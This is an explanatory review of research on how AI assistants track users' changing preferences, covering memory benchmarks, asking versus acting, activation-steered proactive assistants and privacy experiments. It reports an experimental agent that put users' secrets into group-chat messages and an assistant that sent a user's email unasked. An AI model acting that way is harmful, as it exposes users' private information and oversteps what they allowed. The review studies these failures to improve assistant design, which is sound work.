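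Li and colleagues then tested whether adding any sentence would have helped. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox did not change GPT-6 Astra's score, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised the score by 16.9 points. This is good evidence that the model had not worked out the change in preference by itself. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, whose score rose by 4.6 points with the irrelevant sentence and by 6.7 with the paraphrase.

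Inferring a user's preferences is only part of the problem, because GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after reading what the user now preferred. When shown one reply at a time, it identified the preference the reply was meant to reflect 82 per cent of the time. But it often failed to use a preference it had just read, as did the models in VitaBench when given the user's true preferences.

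A model can infer the new preference only if the event implies it. To check whether it did, three annotators read what the user had said about the event, along with her profile and old preference, and chose which of the five preferences described her afterwards. Their task was much easier than the models', since they read one short conversation and knew which preference to think about. Even so, at least two of them chose the intended answer on only 86.7 per cent of 60 questions, and all three chose it on 70 per cent.

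The 25 models averaged 29.9 per cent even on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the intended answer, so the disputed answers don't explain the low scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 per cent on these questions with the full history. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2 per cent, so at least one current model can make most of the inferences that the annotators agreed on.

### Why searching the history does not help

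Li and colleagues also gave five models only the ten messages that best matched the question, by keywords or by meaning, instead of the full history. Every model did worse than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent with keyword search, and to about 40 per cent with searches by meaning. The share of wrong answers that followed the old preference rose from about 30 per cent to between 37 and 47 per cent.

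The search fails because the event and the request are about different things. A message about a restaurant fire has little in common with a request for confidence before a debate. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 per cent of questions, whereas a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1 per cent. At the front door, a search for "courier" would find "let the couriers in" but miss "there was a break-in next door". *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage outdated memories, also points out that they may still be highly relevant to the request, so a search will keep returning them.

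The assistant could instead write notes when the user mentions the event, before receiving the later question. Li and colleagues had the two newer models do this with the relevant conversations, and told them to record any preference that had changed and why. Using these notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0 per cent, both lower than when they read the conversations directly. Rewritten notes can catch a change, as one summary in VitaBench did, but they will omit any change the model fails to infer, such as a fire changing how someone wants to be encouraged.

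### Finding the evidence without using it

Even when a search finds the right message, the assistant may not act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says she enjoys cycling to work every day, then months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. An assistant that plans her commute after that shouldn't suggest cycling.

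Each scenario has three test questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another assumes that it does, and the third is an ordinary request that depends on it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall, but its accuracy varied greatly by question type.

| Question | New evidence about the same fact | New evidence about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
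| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan her bike maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The broken leg belongs in the right-hand column because the remark is about the user's health, while the old fact is about her commute. The burglary and the door are also indirectly related. The questions in the first column are easier because both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland.

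Models readily accept outdated assumptions, as the middle row shows. GPT-5.4 rejected only 2 per cent of them. However, if the user herself says that she cycles every day, this is new evidence that she has started again, and contradicting her could be a mistake. The safest reply would be to ask whether her leg has healed.

Chao and colleagues also examined the workings of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. For ordinary requests, its search found the new evidence about two-thirds of the time, but it still gave a wrong answer in 79 per cent of those cases. The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. It often retrieved the related old note, but flagged only 3.3 per cent of these notes for updating. Both versions then stayed in memory, and nothing marked the old one as out of date.

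The researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, decides this as soon as new evidence arrives. It searches for old notes that the evidence could affect, including notes on other subjects, and marks each as current, outdated or unresolved. Running on GPT-4o-mini, it raised the model's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the improvement came on direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32 per cent for evidence about the same fact and 43 per cent for evidence about a related one, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the front-door example, a design like this could at least prompt the assistant to review its delivery instructions after the user mentions a burglary.

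Much of what STALE measures is a change in circumstances, though, which need not involve preference drift. A woman with a broken leg may like cycling as much as ever. An assistant that deleted her preference would be wrong again once she recovered, so it should suspend the old note instead of deleting it. *PACMI* also argues for keeping outdated memories as historical records.

Two other tests cover preference changes other than reversals. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten users whose preferences emerge and become more detailed over hundreds of conversations, including some with ambiguous or inconsistent remarks. Memory systems that link related conversations identified preferences more precisely than a plain search of the old chats and needed less text, but they still had difficulty keeping a consistent picture of the user over time and across subjects. At the front door,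 this kind of test would check whether an assistant could add "couriers only" to an existing instruction.

The other test is Memora, by Uddin and colleagues (2026). Li and colleagues describe it as covering frequent additions, revisions and deletions over up to three months, and as penalising answers that rely on outdated memories. Without such a penalty, a system can score well by remembering everything, including what it should have stopped using.

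### What people want when a preference is in doubt

HorizonBench's multiple-choice format doesn't let the model ask a question, which is often what an uncertain assistant should do. In the human survey behind it, only about 8 per cent of ratings linked to events were part of a large change. If a burglary had the same chance of turning a user against unlocked doors, the probability that she wants the door unlocked for a courier would fall from 0.97 to 0.89. With the original front-door values, the assistant should ask when this probability is between 0.2 and 0.95, so after the burglary it should ask before unlocking the door, even though she probably hasn't changed her mind.

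Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied how an assistant should reply when it is unsure what a user prefers. They distinguish settled, uncertain and revised preferences. In their example, a user tells the assistant that she likes savoury food. Later she is trying out local bakeries, and finally she mentions something sweet she has grown to like. Annotators read 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian, and chose among replies that handled the user's preference in different ways.

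| What the preferred reply does | Settled | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledges the change and updates | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The choices fit the decision theory well. People wanted the assistant to act when it had good reason to be confident, and rarely otherwise. When the preference was uncertain, 55 per cent chose a reply that asked a question, and 27 per cent chose one that offered options, which lets the user decide without first answering a question.

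Many also wanted the assistant to ask a question after the preference had been revised. This makes sense because Dey and colleagues count a preference as revised only until the user states the new one. Until then, the assistant has reason to stop relying on the old preference but may not know what to do instead.

These percentages come from people judging conversations between a fictional user and an assistant. The judges didn't have to answer the questions themselves, and a user who had been asked one every day for six months might be tired of them and choose differently. The judges also appear to have been the 15 professional annotators who checked the benchmark. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 80 per cent of a trial set, which may have favoured people who shared the researchers' view of a good reply.

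### Recognising a suitable reply and writing one

Dey and colleagues then tested eight models on 25,006 turns of simulated conversation, using the annotators' choices to define which kinds of reply were suitable. Each model sometimes chose from four ready-made replies, two of them suitable, and sometimes wrote its own. When a model wrote its own reply, a panel of language models classified the reply by its main approach.

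| Task | Settled | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a suitable reply from four | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Writes a suitable reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Writes a suitable reply when told which approach to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

When the models wrote freely, most of their unsuitable replies to uncertain and revised preferences simply used the information they already had. This happened in 59 per cent of replies to uncertain preferences and 52 per cent of replies to revised ones. GPT-5.4 did best, giving suitable replies to 62 per cent of uncertain preferences and 68 per cent of revised ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave suitable replies to 22 and 24 per cent.

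The multiple-choice scores overstate how well the models recognise a good reply, because guessing gives 50 per cent. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the suitable reply, a score of 82.4 per cent means it recognised one about 65 per cent of the time, which is still much more often than it wrote one. The models also had little trouble carrying out an approach that someone else had chosen, so their main difficulty was choosing one.

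The models' score also depends on how replies that combine approaches are counted. About nine in ten replies to uncertain preferences acted on the old preference to some extent, often while also asking a question or offering alternatives. If a reply gets credit for containing any suitable element, the models' score for uncertain preferences rises to about 48 per cent. Recommending a savoury pie before asking whether the user still prefers savoury food does little harm, but if an assistant unlocks the door for a courier before asking, the question comes too late to keep the courier out.

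Changing the prompt hardly helped. Dey and colleagues tried explaining the five approaches, asking the models to reason step by step, and showing them worked examples. The examples had the largest effect. They raised scores by 3.5 points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 for revised ones, but lowered them by 3.4 for settled ones. The models had become more cautious in general and also hesitated when they should have acted.

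Telling the models which preferences were settled, uncertain or revised made even less difference, changing scores by less than one point. In HorizonBench, by contrast, one sentence stating the user's new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points, because the model could apply it directly. A warning that a preference is uncertain gives the model no instruction to follow, and the models that received such warnings mostly carried on as before. This suggests that labelling an old note "may be outdated" isn't enough, and that the program may also need a rule that makes the assistant ask before acting on such a note.

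Training worked better. In four open models, Dey and colleagues could detect from internal activity whether a preference was settled, uncertain or revised, and which approach the model was about to take. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and altering the preference signal barely changed the replies. They therefore added a training reward for choosing approaches in roughly the proportions that people had preferred in each situation.

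Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average share of suitable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent, and the added reward raised it to 65.5 per cent. The users in these tests had not appeared in the training data. However, language models wrote the training and test conversations and judged the replies. Even after training with the added reward, a simulated user found only 48 per cent of the replies acceptable.

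### From styles of reply to door locks

About three-quarters of the conversations planned for HorizonBench involve emotional support, storytelling or romance, and many of the preferences concern how the assistant should talk. Dey and colleagues include more practical subjects, such as restaurants, hotels and finance, but in both tests the assistant only replies to messages. If it tells a story when the user wanted a plan, she can correct it in her next message. In the front-door calculation, *h* would be close to zero, so acting on a doubtful preference would often be reasonable. Both tests count every mistake equally, so a high score wouldn't show that a model checks with the user before acting when a mistake could do serious harm.

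The closest they come to autonomy tolerance is a preference about how much the assistant should involve the user. In one of Dey and colleagues' examples, a user wants a restaurant recommendation and tells the assistant that it already has the information it needs. The flawed reply asks her another question. This usefully tests whether an assistant notices that someone is tired of questions. But wanting a recommendation without further questions is different from wanting the assistant to book the table. The students who used OpenClaw made a similar distinction when it sent their email unasked.

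Neither Li and colleagues nor Dey and colleagues report results for privacy preferences. Models probably also have difficulty linking an event to an old privacy instruction, since a user who mentions a new flatmate may not think about what the kitchen speaker reads aloud. Some of these links may be easier to infer than those in HorizonBench, since a burglary is a more obvious reason to lock the door than a restaurant fire is to prefer plans to stories. In a direct test, simulated users could mention such events in passing before a courier arrives at the door. The model would have to unlock the door, ask the user or have the parcel left outside, and an unwanted unlocking would lower its score far more than an unnecessary question.

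## Experiments in which people judge adaptive assistants

Simulated users can score an assistant's replies, but only people can report whether they trust an assistant that learns about them. In one experiment, a proactive assistant learned from some participants' feedback but not from others'. Another experiment had an agent speak for participants in a group chat, and varied how much access it had to their secrets and how freely it could send messages.

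### An assistant trained on simulated people

An assistant that offers help unasked has to start deciding when to speak before it knows its user, and a few bad interruptions may lead the user to switch it off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an assistant on simulated people before adapting it to real ones.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, simulated 1,000 adults with backgrounds based on American census statistics. It planned a week of activities for each simulated adult and generated their reactions to offers of help during that week, along with explanations of what they would have preferred. The explanations covered timing, priorities, how much control to keep, message style, and differences between situations. Xuan and colleagues used about 100,000 of these examples to train a language model small enough to run on a phone.

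The second stage adapts the model to one person without changing its weights. After each offer, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate the five matters from 1 to 5, and write what she would have preferred. A rejection, an ignored offer or a rating below 3 triggers an adjustment. The program compares the model's internal activity when it processes her comment with its activity when it processes the reply she disliked. The average difference gives a direction, *v*, from unwanted towards wanted behaviour. The program adds the five directions to the model's internal state, *h*, when it writes later replies:

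*h′* = *h* + *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*₅*v*₅

In this technique, called activation steering, each *α* sets the strength of one adjustment. Repeated complaints about the same thing raise *α*, up to a limit, and it shrinks when no recent feedback supports the adjustment.

With GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, the untrained model's choice to speak or stay silent matched the user's wishes at 14 per cent of moments. This rose to 82 per cent after the first stage and 88 per cent with steering, so most of the gain came from learning about people in general. Agreement was only 55 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the user and 40 per cent when Llama-3.1-70B did.

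### Ratings after ten storyboards

Xuan and colleagues then recruited 34 people, 29 of them under 35, for a session of about an hour. Participants first compared pairs of replies to everyday situations, and preferred the personalised one in 62 per cent of cases. The 95 per cent interval would be 57 to 67 per cent if each person's ten choices were independent, and 46 to 78 per cent if all ten reflected one underlying taste. The personalised replies were tailored to simulated people's preferences, so this result suggests that the assistant's replies were better in general, not that they fitted the participants individually.

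Each participant then went through ten illustrated situations. After each one, she rated the assistant's timing, intrusiveness, usefulness, relevance and respect for her control, and could write what it should do differently. The researchers randomly assigned her to one of three assistants:

- The static assistant used the same average preferences throughout and ignored her feedback.
- The adaptive assistant updated its steering after each round of feedback.
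- The mixed assistant alternated between adaptive and static replies.

To avoid giving away the purpose, the researchers told participants that they were comparing "pre-configured assistant personalities".

On average, the adaptive group gave higher ratings than the static group for trust, for comfort and willingness to use the assistant again, and for overall satisfaction. The mixed group's ratings generally fell in between. Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because the groups were too small to test them reliably. With about 11 people per group and a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

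Even a large difference would be hard to interpret. The static group gave feedback ten times, and several participants noticed that their feedback seemed to change nothing. People may lose trust in an assistant simply because it collects feedback without using it. The static assistant also never learned anything about the individual, so it doesn't represent one-time personalisation. A closer test would include an assistant that learned during the first five situations and then stopped.

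In their comments, participants valued fewer interruptions during focused work, shorter messages after they had asked for brief ones, and more caution when they wanted more control. In each case, they could connect the change to their own feedback. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people value learning that is stable and correctable. They also suggest that fast but opaque inference may be uncomfortable, though this is their interpretation, and they report no such complaint from participants.

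Such discomfort is unsurprising. If an assistant stops making suggestions after a user ignores one, she can't tell whether it has inferred that she dislikes the subject, the time of day or unrequested help in general, so she doesn't know what to correct. Activation steering has this problem too, because she can't interpret its numerical adjustments, although new feedback can reverse them.

### An agent that knows the user's secrets

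In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 450 American adults. Each participant supplied real information for a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip, including three things they wouldn't want the others in the conversation to know, such as a debt or a doctor's appointment. An agent then spoke for the participant in a text chat with two largely scripted characters.

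The agent had access to everything the user had supplied, to everything except the secrets, or to nothing. It needed the user's approval for every message, only for messages that a separate program flagged as sensitive, or for none. The three levels of access and three levels of approval made nine groups of 50 participants. Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern, their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it again on seven-point scales.

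Personalisation that ignored people's privacy preferences raised their concern. Among participants who approved every message, concern was 1.39 points higher when the agent had full access than when it couldn't see the secrets (95 per cent interval about 0.7 to 2.1). Their concern was justified, because with full access the agent put at least one secret into a message for every participant. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to people noticing sensitive information in the messages and partly to their feeling less control over it.

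The table shows how much full access raised concern and lowered trust, calculated from the published regression results.

| Effect of full access | User approves every message | Agent asks only in risky cases | Agent never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra concern, compared with no personal information | 2.07 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| Extra concern, compared with access to everything except the secrets | 1.39 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
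| Lost trust, compared with no personal information | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Lost trust, compared with access to everything except the secrets | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

All four effects were smaller when the agent asked only in risky cases than when the user approved every message, but only the reductions in the first row (1.82 points, interval 0.9 to 2.8) and the last row (0.72 points, interval 0.1 to 1.3) are statistically reliable.

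The gap in the first row shrank from both ends. When the agent asked for approval only in risky cases, rather than for every message, concern fell by 0.79 points among people whose agent had full access and rose by 1.03 points among those whose agent had no personal information. The second group had no private information at risk, but may have disliked an agent that sent messages without showing them first.

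In the full-access condition, participants rated their sense of control 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale (interval 0.09 to 0.84) when the agent asked for approval only in risky cases than when it asked about every message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people, and that rarer requests come when people have a reason to decide.

They also report that asking only in risky cases helped people notice leaks, but the evidence is weak. With full access, 34 of 50 participants noticed sensitive information when the agent asked only in risky cases, compared with 31 of the 50 who approved every message and 29 of the 50 who could only watch. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Of those who noticed, 28 removed at least one secret when the agent asked only in risky cases, and 30 did so when they approved every message. Asking only in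 risky cases therefore didn't protect more people than asking every time, though it may have protected nearly as many with fewer questions.

The program that flagged risky messages missed 61 leaks and raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages. It judged sensitivity by general standards rather than by the participant's own list of secrets. If a user became more sensitive about privacy, such a program would keep asking about the same things.

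Each participant used one version of the agent in a 12-to-15-minute study and rated it once. The experiment therefore compares groups at a single point in time and doesn't measure preference drift. Someone who had let an agent use their calendar for six months might react less strongly to a leak than a new user because they were used to the agent, or more strongly because they had come to rely on its discretion.

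### Comfort after an hour and after months

An hour is too short for a preference to drift, or for a user to find out what an assistant does with information she gave it months earlier. The storyboards also had no consequences for participants, and the relatives and colleagues in the group chat were fictional. Ratings may reflect the novelty of an assistant that responds to feedback, and that novelty could wear off within a few weeks.

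People can also be comfortable because they haven't noticed a problem. In the group chat, 56 of the 150 participants whose agent had full access didn't think its messages contained sensitive information, although each of them had a secret revealed. A high comfort rating from such a participant is poor evidence that they would accept the leak.

Over several months, comfort can also rise because people become resigned, as Carrie did with her Google Home, or because those who dislike the assistant stop using it. A long trial would therefore need to record corrections and disabled features, follow up with people who quit, and ask participants whether they would still allow the monitoring if refusing it had no drawbacks.

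### Reasoning from earlier decisions

An agent that asks its user only in risky cases must be able to tell which cases are risky for that user. ARIEL, the system presented in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025), infers this from the user's earlier decisions about sharing data. It describes each request by the type of data, whose it is, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or conditions.

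In ARIEL, a language model first arranges possible values into levels, for example by ranking types of data by sensitivity. When a new request arrives, the model assigns it and each earlier request to these levels. A fixed rule then checks whether an earlier decision implies the same answer now. In one example, a user let her bank have her full Social Security number to open an account. Her approval also covers a later request from the bank for only part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision implies an answer, ARIEL prompts the user for one.

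Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on public data about smart-home assistants and education. For requests that users would approve, ARIEL reduced the error in the F1 score by up to 40.6 per cent compared with a language model that judged requests from the same earlier decisions. If the language model alone had scored 0.80, for example, this reduction would raise the score to 0.88. ARIEL remained effective with as few as 20 earlier decisions.

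ARIEL can't detect that a user has changed her mind, because it assumes her earlier decisions still hold. Suppose she once let couriers into the hall. ARIEL would infer that they may also leave a box just inside the door, since that is less intrusive. After a burglary she may want neither, but ARIEL wouldn't ask, because it would still apply the old approval to both. The more conclusions a program can draw from one approval, the more mistakes it makes when that approval is outdated.

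The same structure makes these mistakes easier to undo. The program can trace a decision to the earlier one behind it, so if she withdraws an approval, it can also withdraw everything it inferred from that approval. The program should also ask her about contradictions. If she refuses to share part of a number that she once shared in full, either the ranking is wrong or her preference has changed.

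Asking her periodically would also catch changes that produce no contradiction, but it is inefficient. If decisions go out of date at 11 per cent a year, the rough rate from the old Facebook posts, checking all 20 every three months would take 80 questions a year to find about two changes. The program could instead check only the approvals that support the most other decisions.

### What continual observation costs the user

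Watching a user lets the assistant ask fewer questions but adds to the data stored about her, and she may object to this more each month if her privacy sensitivity is rising. The front-door values give a rough idea of how much watching is worth. Suppose there are 300 deliveries a year and an 11 per cent chance that her preference changes during the year. If the change comes halfway through on average and a frozen model then loses 1.4 per delivery, the expected loss is 0.11 × 150 × 1.4, or about 23. Watching is therefore worthwhile only if it burdens her by less than about 0.08 per delivery, which is under half the original burden of one question.

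Corrections alone would prevent most of this loss. If she voices a fifth of her objections and the assistant updates after the first complaint, it unlocks when she doesn't want it to about five times over 12 or 13 deliveries. The expected loss falls to about 0.006 per delivery. Watching then adds very little, unless one unwanted unlocking does far more harm than the value of 4 assumed here. Learning from corrections needs only a record of what the assistant did and how she responded.

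A user who becomes more sensitive about privacy may turn the monitoring off. The assistant then loses its evidence but may keep its old permissions. It should treat her turning off the monitoring as a sign that she has changed, and ask before taking further actions that expose her home or her data.

An assistant with less access to private information isn't necessarily less useful. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 89 per cent of participants found the agent useful when it couldn't see their secrets, compared with 81 per cent when it could. However, the secrets weren't necessary for the conversation, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant that needs private information to do its job.

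### Local models, editable memory and expiry

Keeping the data on the user's own device is one way to reduce the exposure. Coco's screen-watching component can run on one computer with a high-end consumer graphics card. To make this practical, Shao and colleagues have it discard nearly identical screenshots and postpone learning until the user is idle. The smaller assistant built by Xuan and colleagues adapts through steering, which worked nearly as well in simulation as a method that retrains the model on users' feedback. Its timing matched users' wishes at 87.5 per cent of moments, compared with 89.6 per cent for the retraining method.

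Local processing can keep raw data from the company, but it doesn't protect the user from other people in the house or from what the agent discloses to others. The group chat leaks were in messages the agent wrote, and an agent running on the user's phone could have written the same messages. It is also unclear how much local processing reassures people, because participants in the storyboard study used a website.

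A visible, editable memory gives users another kind of control. In the group-chat experiment, people who felt one point more in control of their information were about half a point less concerned about privacy, but this was an association, and the experiment did not test an editable memory. Visibility also helps only if people notice what is wrong, and more than a third of participants overlooked their own secrets in a chat with five messages from the agent. A memory may contain hundreds of notes, so the assistant could show the relevant one before it acts, for example, "You told me in March to let couriers in. Is that still right?"

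Expiry limits both how much data an assistant keeps and how long it can act on a permission the user has forgotten. In Xuan and colleagues' assistant, adjustments fade when no recent feedback supports them, and its behaviour returns towards the average for all users. They didn't test this fading separately, and it could undo a successful correction. If a user complains about the unlocked door and the assistant stops unlocking it, she has no reason to complain again. If the program counts her silence as a lack of support, the correction will fade and the assistant may start unlocking the door again.

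Permissions and refusals should therefore expire differently. The assistant should ask again before acting on an old permission to unlock the door, but a refusal should stand until the user lifts it. Raw recordings can expire much sooner than either. Once they are deleted, the assistant can't check whether it misread the user in the first month, so it would have to ask.
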